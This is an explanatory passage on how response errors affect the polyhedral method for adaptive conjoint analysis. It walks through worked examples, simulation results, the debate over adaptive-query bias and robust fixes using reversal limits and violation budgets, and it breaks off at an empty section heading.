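Misreading an attribute can affect a person's answer to every query that involves it. In *Colorectal cancer screening preferences among physicians and individuals at average risk*, some people in the pilot study misunderstood the true-positive and true-negative rates of the screening tests. These are the shares of people with and without the disease whom a test classifies correctly. The researchers added training to the survey and a quiz to check that people had understood it.

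Suppose the respondent with w = 0.30 misreads the scale of the second attribute, so that every loss on it seems half as large as it is. They accept a trade if

0.3(1 − t) > 0.7 × t/2

This holds whenever t is below about 0.46. All their answers fit a weight of 0.46, and the region shrinks toward that value. They would give the same answers if asked again, and no individual answer would look strange. More queries, or a better rule for choosing them, would not correct the estimate, so the researcher would have to find the misunderstanding.

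Preferences can also form or change during the questionnaire. Suppose someone's w is initially 0.6, and they correctly accept the first trade at t = 0.5. The query makes them think harder about what they would be giving up, and their w falls to 0.30. Their next three answers match those in the table above, so the region again ends up between 0.5 and 0.5625. Every answer was correct when they gave it, but the region excludes their current preferences. The researcher has to decide which preferences to measure. If they choose the later, more considered ones, the early answers should count for less.

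In the polyhedral method, the earliest answers make the largest cuts to the set of possible utility parameters. These answers may also be the least reliable, because experiments with repeated choices have found that people become more consistent with practice.

### Warning signs

After a wrong cut, correct answers shrink the region towards that cut. An estimate that stays close to an old cut while the region shrinks is therefore a reason to suspect that the cut was wrong. In the example, each of the three answers after the first moves the region's upper end towards 0.5, and none moves its lower end.

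The strength of this evidence depends on how common mistakes are. Suppose every value of w is equally likely at the start and each answer has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. After an acceptance at 0.5 followed by three refusals, the probability that w is below 0.5 is 44 percent. After five refusals it is 76 percent. The evidence is not conclusive, because an accurate respondent with w = 0.51 would give the same answers.

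With many partworths, the pattern is harder to see. One test is to drop each inequality in turn and recalculate the estimate. If the researcher drops the first answer in the example, the region runs from 0 to 0.5625 and its centre moves from 0.53 to 0.28. Dropping the fourth answer moves the centre by only 0.03. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the first answer, which makes it the best one to check, although the test does not prove that it was wrong.

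A good fit to past choices is no reassurance, because the analytic centre fits every answer, including the wrong ones.

### Repeated queries

The researcher can ask about the first trade again. Health research surveys often repeat a question as a check. *Understanding Uptake of Digital Health Products*, for example, showed people 12 choices, repeated the fourth one later, and left the repeat out of the analysis.

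In *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents*, only 57.9 percent of choices matched when respondents saw the same set again. They could choose one of two services or opt out. Few opted out, so tossing a coin between the two services would have produced a match a little under half of the time. Yet the overall share choosing each option hardly changed. A study of average preferences can tolerate a lot of individual inconsistency, but the polyhedral method builds each person's region from that person's answers alone.

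A researcher can disguise a repeated query by adding the same amount to an attribute of both profiles. This leaves the cut unchanged, since the cut depends only on the difference between the profiles. The respondent is then less likely to remember their earlier answer, but the repeat will not expose a misreading that affects both versions.

If the two answers disagree, at least one is wrong, and with a constant error rate, each is equally likely to be the wrong one. A third answer can break the tie. With an error rate of 10 percent, the majority of three answers is wrong 2.8 percent of the time.

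This protection reduces precision. If a respondent answers 12 queries and the researcher asks about every cut three times, there are only four cuts. The final interval then has an 89 percent chance of containing the true value, compared with 28 percent for 12 separate cuts, but it is 1/16 wide instead of 1/4,096. Repeating only the first one or two queries may be a better compromise, since mistakes there tend to do the most harm.

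Another option is a query whose cut lies well outside the region, such as t = 0.4 in the example. Anyone whose parameters lie in the region should accept this trade, most without much difficulty. Under the logit model, a refusal is therefore stronger evidence of an earlier mistake than a changed answer at t = 0.5 would be.

An even more extreme version is a dominance test, in which one profile is better than the other in every way. The colorectal cancer study ended with one, and also repeated an earlier choice. Failing a dominance test suggests that the respondent is not paying attention, but passing provides little evidence about the harder choices, where most mistakes occur. The polyhedral method's criteria exclude dominated profiles, so the researcher has to add this test separately.

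### Held-back queries

A researcher can also hold some queries back to test the estimate instead of using them to make cuts. In a study of wine buyers, Toubia and colleagues (2007) held back the last two of each set of 12 queries. Those two were random, while a question-selection method designed the first ten. Respondents later ranked six cases of wine in a task with a different layout, and most had a chance of winning one of the cases. Abernethy and colleagues held back four random queries, which followed 16 designed ones with no visible transition.

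Random queries can contradict the estimate because nothing forces their cuts to cross the region. But they are a weak test of a single respondent. In the example, the estimate of 0.53 predicts the wrong choice only if the cut falls between 0.30 and 0.53. If the cuts are random and the respondent still makes mistakes 10 percent of the time, the estimate would have a 74 percent chance of failing at least one of four held-back queries. A perfectly accurate estimate would still have a 34 percent chance of failing at least one, because of new mistakes. Held-back queries are better suited to comparing methods across hundreds of people.

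*Understanding Uptake of Digital Health Products* reports no consensus on what to do with respondents who fail these checks. It notes that answering a repeated question differently does not violate random utility theory, in which utilities include random shocks. Removing everyone who does so would therefore also remove people who are behaving as the theory predicts.

The polyhedral method has no procedure for using a failed check. If the respondent declines the trade at t = 0.4, adding that answer to the others leaves no possible value of w, and ignoring it leaves the wrong region in place. Computer scientists study a closely related problem, binary search for a hidden item when some answers are wrong. *Noisy (Binary) Searching* (2021) describes one earlier remedy, which adds steps to verify the search's progress and backtrack. To do the same, the polyhedral method would need a way to withdraw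 a cut.

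## How much accuracy do wrong answers cost in experiments?

Toubia and colleagues (2007) acknowledge that response errors can propagate in the original polyhedral method. Simulations are the most direct way to measure the resulting loss of accuracy, because the researcher knows each simulated respondent's true partworths and can compare them with the estimates. With real people, the researcher can only check how well the estimates predict other choices.

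### The 2004 simulations

Toubia and colleagues (2004) simulated products with four features, each with four levels. Each simulated respondent answered 16 queries of four profiles each and made errors according to the logit model. The average partworths of a feature's four levels were −β, −β/3, β/3 and β, with β = 3 for accurate respondents and β = 0.5 for inaccurate ones. Individual partworths varied around these averages, with a variance of 3β in the varied populations and β/2 in the similar ones. Each of the four combinations of accuracy and variation had 1,000 respondents.

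The researchers compared polyhedral queries with three alternatives:

- random queries
- an orthogonal design, a fixed set of queries that is most efficient if every profile is equally likely to be chosen
- a customised design, which uses a pretest on other people to adjust the orthogonal design and then gives everyone the same queries

The customised design had a generous test, since its simulated pretest was free and as large as the main study.

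They estimated the partworths with both the analytic centre and hierarchical Bayes. Hierarchical Bayes assumes that everyone's partworths come from a shared distribution, which it estimates together with each person's partworths. If a person's answers give little information about their partworths, the estimates move towards the population average.

The main measure was the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between the estimated and true partworths. The researchers first rescaled each person's partworths to an average absolute value of 1, so an RMSE of 0.5 is half the size of a typical partworth.

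| Respondents | Estimator | Random | Orthogonal | Customised | Polyhedral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate, varied | Analytic centre | 0.812 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.542 |
| Accurate, varied | Hierarchical Bayes | 0.595 | 0.815 | 0.611 | 0.570 |
| Accurate, similar | Analytic centre | 0.856 | 0.824 | 1.012 | 0.571 |
| Accurate, similar | Hierarchical Bayes | 0.446 | 0.692 | 0.769 | 0.418 |
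| Inaccurate, varied | Analytic centre | 1.116 | 0.950 | 0.993 | 0.880 |
| Inaccurate, varied | Hierarchical Bayes | 0.892 | 0.904 | 0.883 | 0.928 |
| Inaccurate, similar | Analytic centre | 1.206 | 1.012 | 1.086 | 1.103 |
| Inaccurate, similar | Hierarchical Bayes | 1.027 | 0.964 | 1.018 | 1.033 |

Polyhedral queries had the lowest error whenever respondents were accurate. When accurate respondents were also varied and the analytic centre was used as the estimate, the error was 0.542, a third lower than the 0.812 for random queries. Polyhedral queries also gave the best estimate for 69 percent of respondents in that condition.

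Much of that advantage depends on the estimator. The analytic centre does badly with random queries. Hierarchical Bayes reduces the error from random queries to 0.595, leaving polyhedral queries only 4 percent ahead. A researcher who can wait until everyone has answered and use hierarchical Bayes therefore gains much less from polyhedral queries than one who needs an estimate as soon as each person finishes.

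When respondents had similar preferences and answered inaccurately, the orthogonal design did best. Its error under hierarchical Bayes was 0.964, compared with 1.033 for polyhedral queries. Both results are poor, since the errors are about as large as the partworths.

Comparing the accurate, varied respondents with the inaccurate, similar ones isolates the effect of response errors. β and the standard deviation of the partworths are both 3 in the first group and both 0.5 in the second. The groups therefore have the same mix of preferences, except that every partworth is six times as large in the first, and the rescaling removes that difference. With polyhedral queries, the error of the analytic centre roughly doubles, from 0.542 in the first group to 1.103 in the second.

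Noisy answers contain less information under any method, so irreversible cuts don't explain all of that increase. With hierarchical Bayes, the error of random queries also rises between the same two groups, from 0.595 to 1.027. Polyhedral queries go from 4 percent better than random ones to about 1 percent worse. The error of the orthogonal design rises less, from 0.815 to 0.964, partly because this design suits people with small partworths, who come closer to choosing every profile equally often.

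No method was clearly best in the inaccurate, varied condition. Polyhedral queries did best with the analytic centre (0.880), but they had the highest error of the four designs under hierarchical Bayes (0.928). Toubia and colleagues increased the sample to 1,500 respondents and still could not tell which of the leading methods was best. The respondents in this condition were not as error-prone as its name implies. Their partworths had a standard deviation of about 1.2 around averages of at most 0.5, so many of them had fairly strong preferences.

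The researchers also measured how often each estimate predicted a respondent's favourite profile in new sets. The designs differed less on this measure. When respondents were accurate and varied, polyhedral queries with the analytic centre predicted the favourite 63.6 percent of the time, and random queries with hierarchical Bayes did so 62.7 percent of the time. When respondents were inaccurate and similar, hierarchical Bayes predicted the favourite 43.8 percent of the time with the orthogonal design and 41.8 percent with polyhedral queries. Respondents' accuracy affected these predictions far more than the choice of queries did.

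Information about other people can recover some of the lost accuracy. Toubia and colleagues replaced the analytic centre with a weighted average of the centre and the population's mean partworths. This reduced the error for inaccurate, similar respondents to 0.871, lower than any result for that group in the table. It also gave the lowest error in the other three conditions, although the improvement for inaccurate, varied respondents was not statistically significant. But the researchers used the true population mean and variance, which a real study would have to estimate.

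Estimates were about 25 percent more accurate after 16 queries than after 8, and about 12 percent more accurate after 24 than after 16, but the number of queries made little difference to how the designs compared.

These respondents all had linear utility and made independent errors that followed the logit model. None misread an attribute or changed their mind halfway through, so the simulations do not measure how much those mistakes reduce accuracy.

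### The executive education study

The executive education study, in which 354 people each answered 12 polyhedral queries, shows where real respondents might fall between the simulated extremes. Using hierarchical Bayes, Toubia and colleagues estimated values of β between 1.0 and 3.4, with an average of 1.5, compared with 3 for the accurate simulated respondents and 0.5 for the inaccurate ones. The variance of the partworths averaged 1.9 times β, also between the two simulated levels. Polyhedral queries lose their advantage somewhere between β = 3 and β = 0.5, but the simulations didn't test any values in that range, so they don't show whether polyhedral queries were the best choice for these respondents.

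The study could not answer that question either, because it had no comparison group. The business school needed a single questionnaire, so everyone received polyhedral queries.

The analytic centre's score of 100 percent on past choices is not evidence of accuracy, because the centre always lies inside the region that those choices define. The 94 percent score for hierarchical Bayes is more informative, because that method does not have to fit every answer. Its estimates failed to match about 255 of the 4,248 choices. Some of those may have been response errors, and others may have been sincere choices by people with unusual tastes, whose estimates the method had moved too far towards the average. Even this score is only weak evidence of how well the method would predict a thirteenth choice, because it had used all 12 choices to produce the estimates.

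The researchers also tracked how quickly the estimates approached their final values. From the third query onwards, the two estimators converged at about the same rate, but that rate doesn't measure accuracy, because an estimate can converge to a wrong value.

Of the people who began the study's choice questions, 95 percent finished them, which suggests that the questions were manageable. A committee at the school found the results intuitive, and the school redesigned its 12-month programmes, adding a more flexible format. The study shows that the method is practical, but it does not measure how much wrong answers reduce accuracy.

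### Laptop bags and real money

Toubia and colleagues (2003) used simulations to compare the earlier, strength-of-preference version of the method with random queries, an efficient fixed design and Adaptive Conjoint Analysis (ACA), a commercial program from Sawtooth Software. ACA first asks people to rate features directly. It then shows them pairs of profiles that it estimates to be nearly equal in utility and asks how much they prefer one to the other.

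The researchers varied how accurately respondents answered, how much they differed from one another and how many queries they received. With few queries, the polyhedral method did best or tied for best in every condition. With many queries, the fixed design did better in some conditions. As in the 2004 simulations, the best estimator depended on the population, and the analytic centre looked most promising when respondents differed a lot or made few errors.

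They used the same kind of question in their laptop-bag experiment with 330 people. The bags had nine features that were present or absent, such as a handle and a mesh pocket, and were priced at $70 or $100 in the questions. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a method for choosing the questions. They assigned 88 people to a fixed orthogonal design and 80 to ACA, which leaves up to 162 for the polyhedral method.

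After the questions, respondents chose one of five bags to buy with part of their $100. No bag was better than another in every respect, so the choice required a trade-off. The researchers could test the estimates on held-back questions (internal validity) and on a purchase that cost the respondents money (external validity).

Polyhedral queries did better in both tests. Hierarchical Bayes predicted well throughout, although the best estimator depended on how the researchers chose the queries. When the bags later went on sale, sales of their features were consistent with the predictions.

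*The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* (Hauser and Toubia, 2005) reports that Orme and King found no significant difference between ordinary ACA and a hybrid in which a third of the queries were polyhedral. It adds that polyhedral queries did significantly better than ACA in the 2003 data when they made up almost the whole questionnaire.

The laptop experiment is the strongest evidence from real behaviour for polyhedral queries, but it provides little evidence about the effect of irreversible cuts. Inconsistent answers about strength of preference eventually leave no parameter values in the region, which reveals an error, whereas a mistaken choice can go unnoticed. The choice version could therefore do worse with error-prone people than the laptop results suggest.

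The way the researchers chose the queries also had a large effect on what the study would have told a manager. Hauser and Toubia compared the average estimates from the orthogonal and ACA groups, converted into dollars:

| Feature | Value from orthogonal queries | Value from ACA queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handle | $15.54 | $27.91 |
| Size | $4.04 | $19.20 |
| Logo | $13.49 | $9.26 |
| Holder for a handheld computer | $5.21 | −$1.29 |

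A company planning to charge $20 for a handle would go ahead if it relied on the ACA figures, but drop the idea if it relied on the orthogonal ones. Different people answered the two sets of queries, and the groups were small, so chance may explain part of the difference. Hauser and Toubia suspected that ACA's way of choosing queries also contributed.

### Can adaptive queries bias the estimates?

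ACA tends to choose pairs that it predicts to be nearly equal in utility, but its predictions depend on earlier answers that may be wrong. When it picks the pair with the smallest predicted difference from many possible pairs, it is likely to pick one whose difference it has underestimated. Hauser and Toubia compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the prize's value.

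Suppose a handle is worth $30 to a buyer and a pocket is worth $20. The program first asks how much more the buyer values a bag with only the handle than one with only the pocket. The correct answer is $10, but the buyer is equally likely to answer $20 too high or $20 too low. For simplicity, assume the buyer's second answer is always correct.

- If the buyer says that the handle is worth $30 more, the pocket seems to be the less valuable feature. The closest comparison is now between a bag with the pocket and a bag with neither feature, so the program asks about that. The buyer correctly answers $20, and the estimate for the handle is 20 + 30 = $50.
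- If the buyer says that the handle is worth $10 less, the program asks about the handle alone. The buyer correctly answers $30, and the estimate for the pocket is 30 + 10 = $40.

The handle's estimate is therefore either $50 or $30, and averages $40. The pocket's estimate is either $20 or $40, and averages $30. Both averages are $10 too high, which is a third of the handle's true value and half of the pocket's. If the program always asked about the pocket second, the handle's estimate would be either $50 or $10, and would average $30, which is correct.

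Hauser and Toubia prove that with two features this procedure always biases both estimates upwards, and the smaller one by a larger proportion. They also simulated 1,000 people with ten features and 20 ACA queries. The smallest partworth was 18 percent too high and the largest about 12 percent too high. Price had one of the smaller partworths, so the estimates overstated how much people cared about money relative to other features. They put the value of the most attractive feature at $142 instead of the correct $150. A manufacturer that could add this feature for $145 would wrongly leave it out.

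They tested the explanation by changing one part of the procedure at a time. When the program no longer looked for pairs of nearly equal utility, a measure of overall bias fell from 4.21 to 0.11. The bias also became insignificant when they kept the same queries but gave the respondents new random errors, which broke the link between earlier mistakes and later queries.

In the laptop data, the estimated response error was 16 percent larger for ACA's balanced queries than for the orthogonal ones. This did not support the argument for balanced queries that hard comparisons make people think more carefully. Hauser and Toubia still describe the practical harm as modest, putting the bias at roughly 12 to 18 percent and the ordinary response error at about 21 percent of total utility.

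The polyhedral method also uses earlier answers to choose queries, so it might have the same problem. In the 2003 simulations, the bias of its strength-of-preference version was at most 1 percent, compared with 6.6 percent for ACA. For the choice version, Hauser and Toubia grouped the true partworths by size and calculated the average error in each group. The pattern of errors did not differ significantly from that of an orthogonal design.

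Individual estimates can be inaccurate even when the average error is small. In the previous section's example of one attribute against another, suppose two people both have a true weight of 0.30. One makes a mistake at the cut at 0.25 and ends up with an estimate of 0.25. The other makes a mistake at the cut at 0.375 and ends up with an estimate of 0.375. Their errors mostly cancel, averaging only about 0.01, but neither estimate will ever reach 0.30. The absence of bias is therefore compatible with the large individual errors in the 2004 simulations.

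### The reply from Bayesian statistics

Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007) argue in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing* that researchers can ignore this bias once they have collected the data. Their shorter account appears in the Sawtooth Software conference proceedings (2008).

They accept that the bias exists in repeated simulations, and produce it in an example with true partworths of 1 and 2. The first two questions cover each feature separately. The next question covers either the difference between the features or their sum, whichever seems likely to be closer to zero given the first two answers. Ordinary least squares, which picks the partworths that minimise the squared errors, gives average estimates of about 1.2 and 2.4.

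Their objection concerns what should count as a problem. Bias is an average over many imaginary data sets, but a researcher has only one real set. A Bayesian asks which partworths are plausible given those particular answers. The information about this comes from the likelihood, the probability of the observed data for each possible list of partworths v. In an adaptive questionnaire, the likelihood is a product:

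P(answer 1 | query 1, v) × P(query 2 | answer 1) × P(answer 2 | query 2, v) × …

The program uses answer 1 to choose query 2 and has no other information about v. Given answer 1, the probability of choosing query 2 is therefore the same for every possible v, so it cancels out in Bayes' theorem. The posterior is the same as if the researcher had planned all the queries in advance.

This does not remove the bias that Hauser and Toubia measured. In the handle example, a Bayesian who starts with no opinion about the values would also estimate the handle at $50 after a first answer that was $20 too high. Hauser and Toubia fix the true partworths and average over possible errors in the answers, while a Bayesian fixes the answers and averages over possible partworths. If the Bayesian's starting distribution matches the real population, the errors in the estimates average out to zero across that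 population, no matter how the program chose the queries, but they don't necessarily average out among people who share the same partworths.

A researcher can use repeated simulations before a study to compare ways of choosing queries, then use the likelihood afterward to work out what the answers imply. Liu and colleagues agree that this is a proper use of simulations, but they leave open whether researchers should use adaptive queries at all.

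The Bayesian argument holds only if the analysis includes every answer that influenced the choice of queries. ACA uses people's direct ratings of features to select pairs, so the cancellation fails if the researcher discards those ratings and analyses only the pairs. In the same Sawtooth Software volume, Otter reports that discarding answers from the early stages of another adaptive questionnaire led to inconsistent conclusions under hierarchical Bayes.

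Using only the paired comparisons, Hauser and Toubia estimated that ACA's queries increased response error by 16 percent. They acknowledged that selection effects might distort this figure, but expected any distortion to make ACA's errors look smaller.

They also argue that hierarchical Bayes does not solve the problem, because the choice of queries depends on people's true preferences as well as their errors. People get a follow-up query about whichever they value less, the pocket or the handle, so the answers about each feature come disproportionately from people who value it little. In one simulation, pooling everyone's answers into a single regression gave average partworths 41 percent lower than orthogonal queries did. They found a significant downward bias under hierarchical Bayes too.

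In their simplest example of this effect, which has no response errors, the problem disappears if the researcher analyses each person's answers together. One answer gives the difference in value between the two features and the other gives the value of the less valuable one, so together they determine both values exactly. Liu and colleagues report that adaptive queries do not affect hierarchical Bayes estimates when the analysis includes all the data.

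The same reasoning applies to polyhedral queries. The algorithm draws its budget at random, but the draw doesn't depend on the respondent's true partworths, so the terms for the queries still cancel. A researcher can therefore analyse the answers with a logit model without correcting for how the algorithm chose the queries. The analytic centre lacks this protection because it in effect assigns zero likelihood to any partworths that contradict even one answer.

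However, a valid analysis cannot make the queries more informative. In the 2004 simulations, hierarchical Bayes estimation allowed for response errors and used every answer. Even so, when respondents answered inaccurately and had similar preferences, polyhedral queries gave a larger error than the fixed orthogonal design.

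## Can the region be kept while allowing for some wrong answers?

A researcher can keep a region of possible partworths and still allow for mistakes by including values that contradict some of the answers. This makes the region larger, and the researcher has to decide how many contradictions to allow, or how serious they can be.

### Repairing an empty region

The 2003 strength-of-preference method already needed a repair of this kind, because its equations eventually contradict one another. Toubia and colleagues then widened every equation v·(x − y) = s into a band,

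s − δ ≤ v·(x − y) ≤ s + δ

and looked for the smallest δ that lets some partworths fit every band.

The printer buyer with true weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) reported differences of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.35. The third should equal the sum of the first two, but it is 0.05 larger. The smallest δ that makes the three reports consistent is a third of this discrepancy, about 0.017. Only one set of weights then fits, approximately (0.517, 0.300, 0.183).

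This is close to the true weights but does not include them. The buyer made the whole error in one report, so the true weights fit only if δ is at least 0.05. The smallest allowance that makes the region non-empty can be too small for the region to include the true weights.

This repair also begins only when the region becomes empty. The region never becomes empty in the choice version, so the researcher has to allow for mistakes without waiting for a contradiction.

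### Slack variables

Suppose the respondent picks x over y in query i. Instead of requiring v·(x − y) ≥ 0, the researcher can require

v·(x − y) ≥ −εᵢ, with εᵢ ≥ 0

The number εᵢ is a slack variable. It measures how far the partworths v violate the answer, in units of utility. (This is not the same as the slack in the definition of the analytic centre.)

If the slack variables were unlimited, every set of partworths would fit, so violations must be penalised or limited. One option is to minimise the total violation, as in methods that refit a single estimate to all the answers. Another is to keep every v whose total violation is below some limit, which gives a region. A third is to limit how many answers v can contradict, regardless of the size of the violations.

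### Reversing answers

Bertsimas and O'Hair (2013), in *Learning Preferences Under Noise and Loss Aversion*, took the third option. They gave each answer a binary variable φᵢ, equal to 0 if the answer stands and 1 if the computer reverses it. Zhang and colleagues write out the inequalities in an appendix that adapts the idea to curved utility functions. Without a small margin that makes the preference strict, they amount to

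- v·(x − y) + Uφᵢ ≥ 0
- v·(x − y) + Uφᵢ ≤ U

where U is a number at least as large as any possible utility difference between the two profiles. If φᵢ = 0, the first line is the usual cut, and the second says only that the difference is at most U, which is always true. If φᵢ = 1, the first line is always true and the second becomes v·(x − y) ≤ 0, which is the opposite cut.

A further inequality limits the number of reversals among m answers:

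φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_m ≤ k

The feasible region now contains every v that satisfies all these inequalities for some permitted choice of reversals. Finding a point in it is a mixed-integer problem, in which some unknowns can take any value and others must be whole numbers. These problems are harder to solve than linear programs, but good software can solve many of them without trying every combination.

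Zhang and colleagues set the limit k as a fraction r of the m answers given so far, so k = rm. If r is 10 percent, the computer cannot reverse any answer until the tenth, when the limit reaches one. The region can then suddenly grow, because values that only a single earlier answer had excluded become possible again. Zhang and colleagues only sketch this idea, and they assume error-free answers in the rest of their paper.

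The region may be in several pieces, so Bertsimas and O'Hair extended the analytic centre from polyhedra to such sets. They then chose the next query to cut the region as close to this centre as possible. Wei and colleagues describe the aim as keeping queries informative even when a limited number of past answers are inconsistent.

Bertsimas and O'Hair also used the region to make decisions. They drew sample partworths from it and optimised the conditional value at risk, the average result over a chosen share of the worst cases. This is less cautious than planning for the single worst case. They used it to represent loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. They built online software for the whole procedure and reported empirical evidence in its favour.

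### One reversal in the example

In the earlier example, a respondent with w = 0.30 wrongly accepts the trade at 0.5 and correctly declines those at 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625, which leaves the range from 0.5 to 0.5625.

Now suppose the researcher allows one wrong answer among the four:

| Reversed answer | Values of w that fit |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.5 to 0.5625 |
| First | 0 to 0.5 |
| Second | None |
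| Third | None |
| Fourth | 0.5625 to 0.625 |

Together these ranges cover everything from 0 to 0.625, so the region includes the true value again. The original method would make its next cut near 0.53, but a designer who aims for the middle of the new region would cut near 0.31. A correct answer can reveal the earlier mistake near 0.31 but not near 0.53.

Suppose the researcher's fifth question asks about a trade at 0.4 and the respondent correctly declines, which implies w ≤ 0.4. This contradicts the first answer, so at least one of the two is wrong. If the first is wrong, w is between 0 and 0.4. If the fifth is wrong, w is between 0.5 and 0.5625. w cannot lie between these two ranges, because a value such as 0.45 would make both answers wrong, and only one wrong answer is allowed.

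Offering a trade at 0.45 would eliminate one of the two ranges. If the respondent correctly declines, only the range from 0 to 0.4 remains. If they accept by mistake, only the range from 0.5 to 0.5625 remains, and that range again excludes the true value because the respondent has now made two mistakes.

If the region becomes empty under a limit on reversals, the respondent has made more mistakes than the limit allows. The smallest limit that leaves any values is therefore the minimum number of mistakes the respondent can have made. The real number can be higher: after the first four answers, the minimum is zero, although one of them is wrong.

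### A budget for the total violation

Vayanos and colleagues limit the size of the violations instead of their number. The region contains every v for which

ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_m ≤ Γ

where each εᵢ is the slack that v needs to fit answer i, and Γ is a budget that the researcher chooses. Respondents can also say that they are indifferent, in which case the utility difference must lie between −εᵢ and εᵢ.

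This region is always a polyhedron, so linear programming still works. It has no gaps, because if two sets of partworths stay within the budget, so does any weighted average of them. The average's violations are no larger than the same weighted average of the two sets' violations.

In the example, the violation of the first answer is 0.5 − w for any w below 0.5, and the violation of the fifth is w − 0.4 for any w above 0.4. Between 0.4 and 0.5 the respondent has violated both, but the total is always

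(0.5 − w) + (w − 0.4) = 0.1

The total violation is larger outside the interval from 0.4 to 0.5, so minimising it selects that interval. Counting mistakes, however, rules out every value between the two ends.

The two rules disagree because counting ignores the size of each mistake. At w = 0.45, two answers are wrong by 0.05 each, for a total violation of 0.1. At the true value of 0.30, only one answer is wrong, but by 0.2. Counting therefore favours 0.30, while total violation favours 0.45. Counting is the better rule if the respondent clicked the wrong button, because the size of the utility difference is then irrelevant. Total violation is the better rule if mistakes happen only when the options are almost equally good, because two near-misses are then more plausible than one large error. In this example the mistake was large, so minimising the total violation leads to the wrong interval.

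The total also depends on the size of the trades, which reversal variables don't account for. If the researcher doubled the gain and the loss in the fifth query, the cut would stay at 0.4, but each violation of that answer would count twice. The total would then be smallest at exactly 0.4. This extra weight makes sense if the shocks to utility stay the same size, because people should make fewer mistakes when more is at stake.

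### Choosing the budget

Vayanos and colleagues suggest basing Γ on the random shocks to utility. If each shock is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, they set

Γ = 2σ√K × erf⁻¹(2p − 1)

after K queries, where p is the desired probability that the budget is large enough and erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, a standard function for normal distributions. For p = 90 percent, this comes to about 1.81 × σ√K.

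The formula assumes that positive and negative shocks can cancel out in the total, but slack variables are never negative, so the 90 percent is only approximate. For short questionnaires, the budget is probably larger than necessary. With normal shocks, the average violation per query is at most about 0.24σ, whichever profiles the researcher shows. The average total for ten queries is therefore at most about 2.4σ, compared with a budget of 5.7σ.

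In the example, the region depends heavily on the choice of σ. With σ = 0.025, the budget after five answers is 0.101, and the region runs from 0.399 to 0.501. The true value lies outside this region, because shocks of that size would almost never cause a mistake on a trade that changes utility by 0.2. With σ = 0.1, the budget is 0.405 and the region runs from 0.09 to 0.66.

The budget grows with each query, so this region can also readmit values it had excluded. With σ = 0.1, the first answer alone leaves w between 0.32 and 1, which excludes the true value of 0.30. After the second answer, the lower limit falls to 0.24, and the region includes the true value again.

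These differences affect decisions. In the earlier choice between option P, with utility w, and option Q, with utility 0.7(1 − w), the respondent would lose 0.19 by taking P. After five answers, the maximum regret of each option is:

| Rule | Values of w left | Maximum regret of P | Maximum regret of Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At most one wrong answer | 0 to 0.4 and 0.5 to 0.5625 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
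| Smallest total violation (0.1) | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Total violation of at most 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Budget for σ = 0.1 (0.405) | 0.09 to 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.43 |

Under the first and last rules, minimax regret correctly recommends Q. Under the second rule, it recommends P and gives 0.02 as the largest possible loss, but the actual loss is 0.19. Under the third, it also recommends P, but the maximum loss it states is correct.

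Vayanos and colleagues argue that their model is more realistic and less conservative than that of Bertsimas and O'Hair, because it permits inconsistent answers only when the preference is marginal. This holds if the budget Γ is small. But Γ limits only the total violation, so a respondent could use all of it on one answer. With σ = 0.1 and ten queries, Γ is 0.57. If the weights sum to one and every attribute runs from 0 to 1, two profiles can differ in utility by at most 1, so a violation of 0.57 is not marginal.

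### Simulations and the housing test

Vayanos and colleagues combine this region with their rule of choosing queries to improve the final recommendation. Planning a whole adaptive questionnaire is too difficult, so they treat each query as if it were the last. They assume the least helpful answer and choose the pair that leads to the best worst-case recommendation.

They compared this approach with five others on randomly generated data sets, using 50 simulated respondents, with and without inconsistent answers. Guaranteed utility is the worst-case utility of the recommended item, on a scale where 0 is the best guarantee without any queries and 1 is the best with complete knowledge. The true rank is the item's position in the respondent's real order of preference, where 1 is the favourite. After ten queries, the results were:

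| Method | Average guaranteed utility | Average true rank | Worst true rank, averaged over data sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vayanos and colleagues | 0.94 | 4.3 | 13.9 |
| Ellipsoidal (Sauré and Vielma) | 0.73 | 4.0 | 19.4 |
| Random queries | 0.70 | 7.1 | 25.4 |
| Probabilistic polyhedral | 0.66 | 5.7 | 27.3 |
| Original polyhedral | 0.64 | 6.7 | 28.4 |
| Bertsimas and O'Hair | 0.59 | 7.8 | 29.9 |

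The new method did much better on guaranteed utility, which it is designed to maximise. The ellipsoidal method, which uses a probability distribution instead of a region, had a slightly better average true rank after ten queries. But the new method's average true rank was better across questionnaires of one to ten queries, at 6.4 compared with 7.6.

Bertsimas and O'Hair's method came last on all three measures, but its lowest guaranteed utility for any respondent was 0.40, compared with 0.25 for the original polyhedral method. The published averages combine consistent and inconsistent respondents, so they don't show whether reversing answers helped the people who made mistakes. They also don't show how much of the new method's lead came from its budget for violations and how much from its choice of queries.

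The housing test used more realistic options. Vayanos and colleagues had records of 22,165 homeless single adults from 16 regional housing systems in the United States, including the help each person received and whether they were still housed a year later. They used these records to estimate the results of 25 possible policies for allocating two kinds of housing support. Each policy was a short decision tree, such as one that gives long-term supportive housing to people with certain answers on a vulnerability survey.

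They described each policy by 17 attributes. One measured effectiveness by how many people would still be housed after a year, two measured how simple the decision tree was, and the other 14 concerned fairness across race, age and gender. They then simulated 50 policy-makers with different weights on these attributes and recommended the policy with the smallest maximum regret.

After seven queries, the method recommended the best of the 25 policies to every simulated policy-maker who answered consistently. When the answers included shocks with σ = 0.025, the recommended policy was always among the policy-maker's top six. The method also did better than all the others on worst-case regret and worst-case rank.

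The researchers also tested what happens if the assumed σ is wrong. On average, the worst true rank changed by about half a place when the computer chose each query after seeing the previous answer, and by 2.4 places when it fixed all the queries in advance. This is encouraging for anyone who has to guess σ. But the simulated mistakes came from normally distributed shocks, so the test does not cover careless mistakes on easy choices. It also involved no real policy-makers.

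### A test with real respondents

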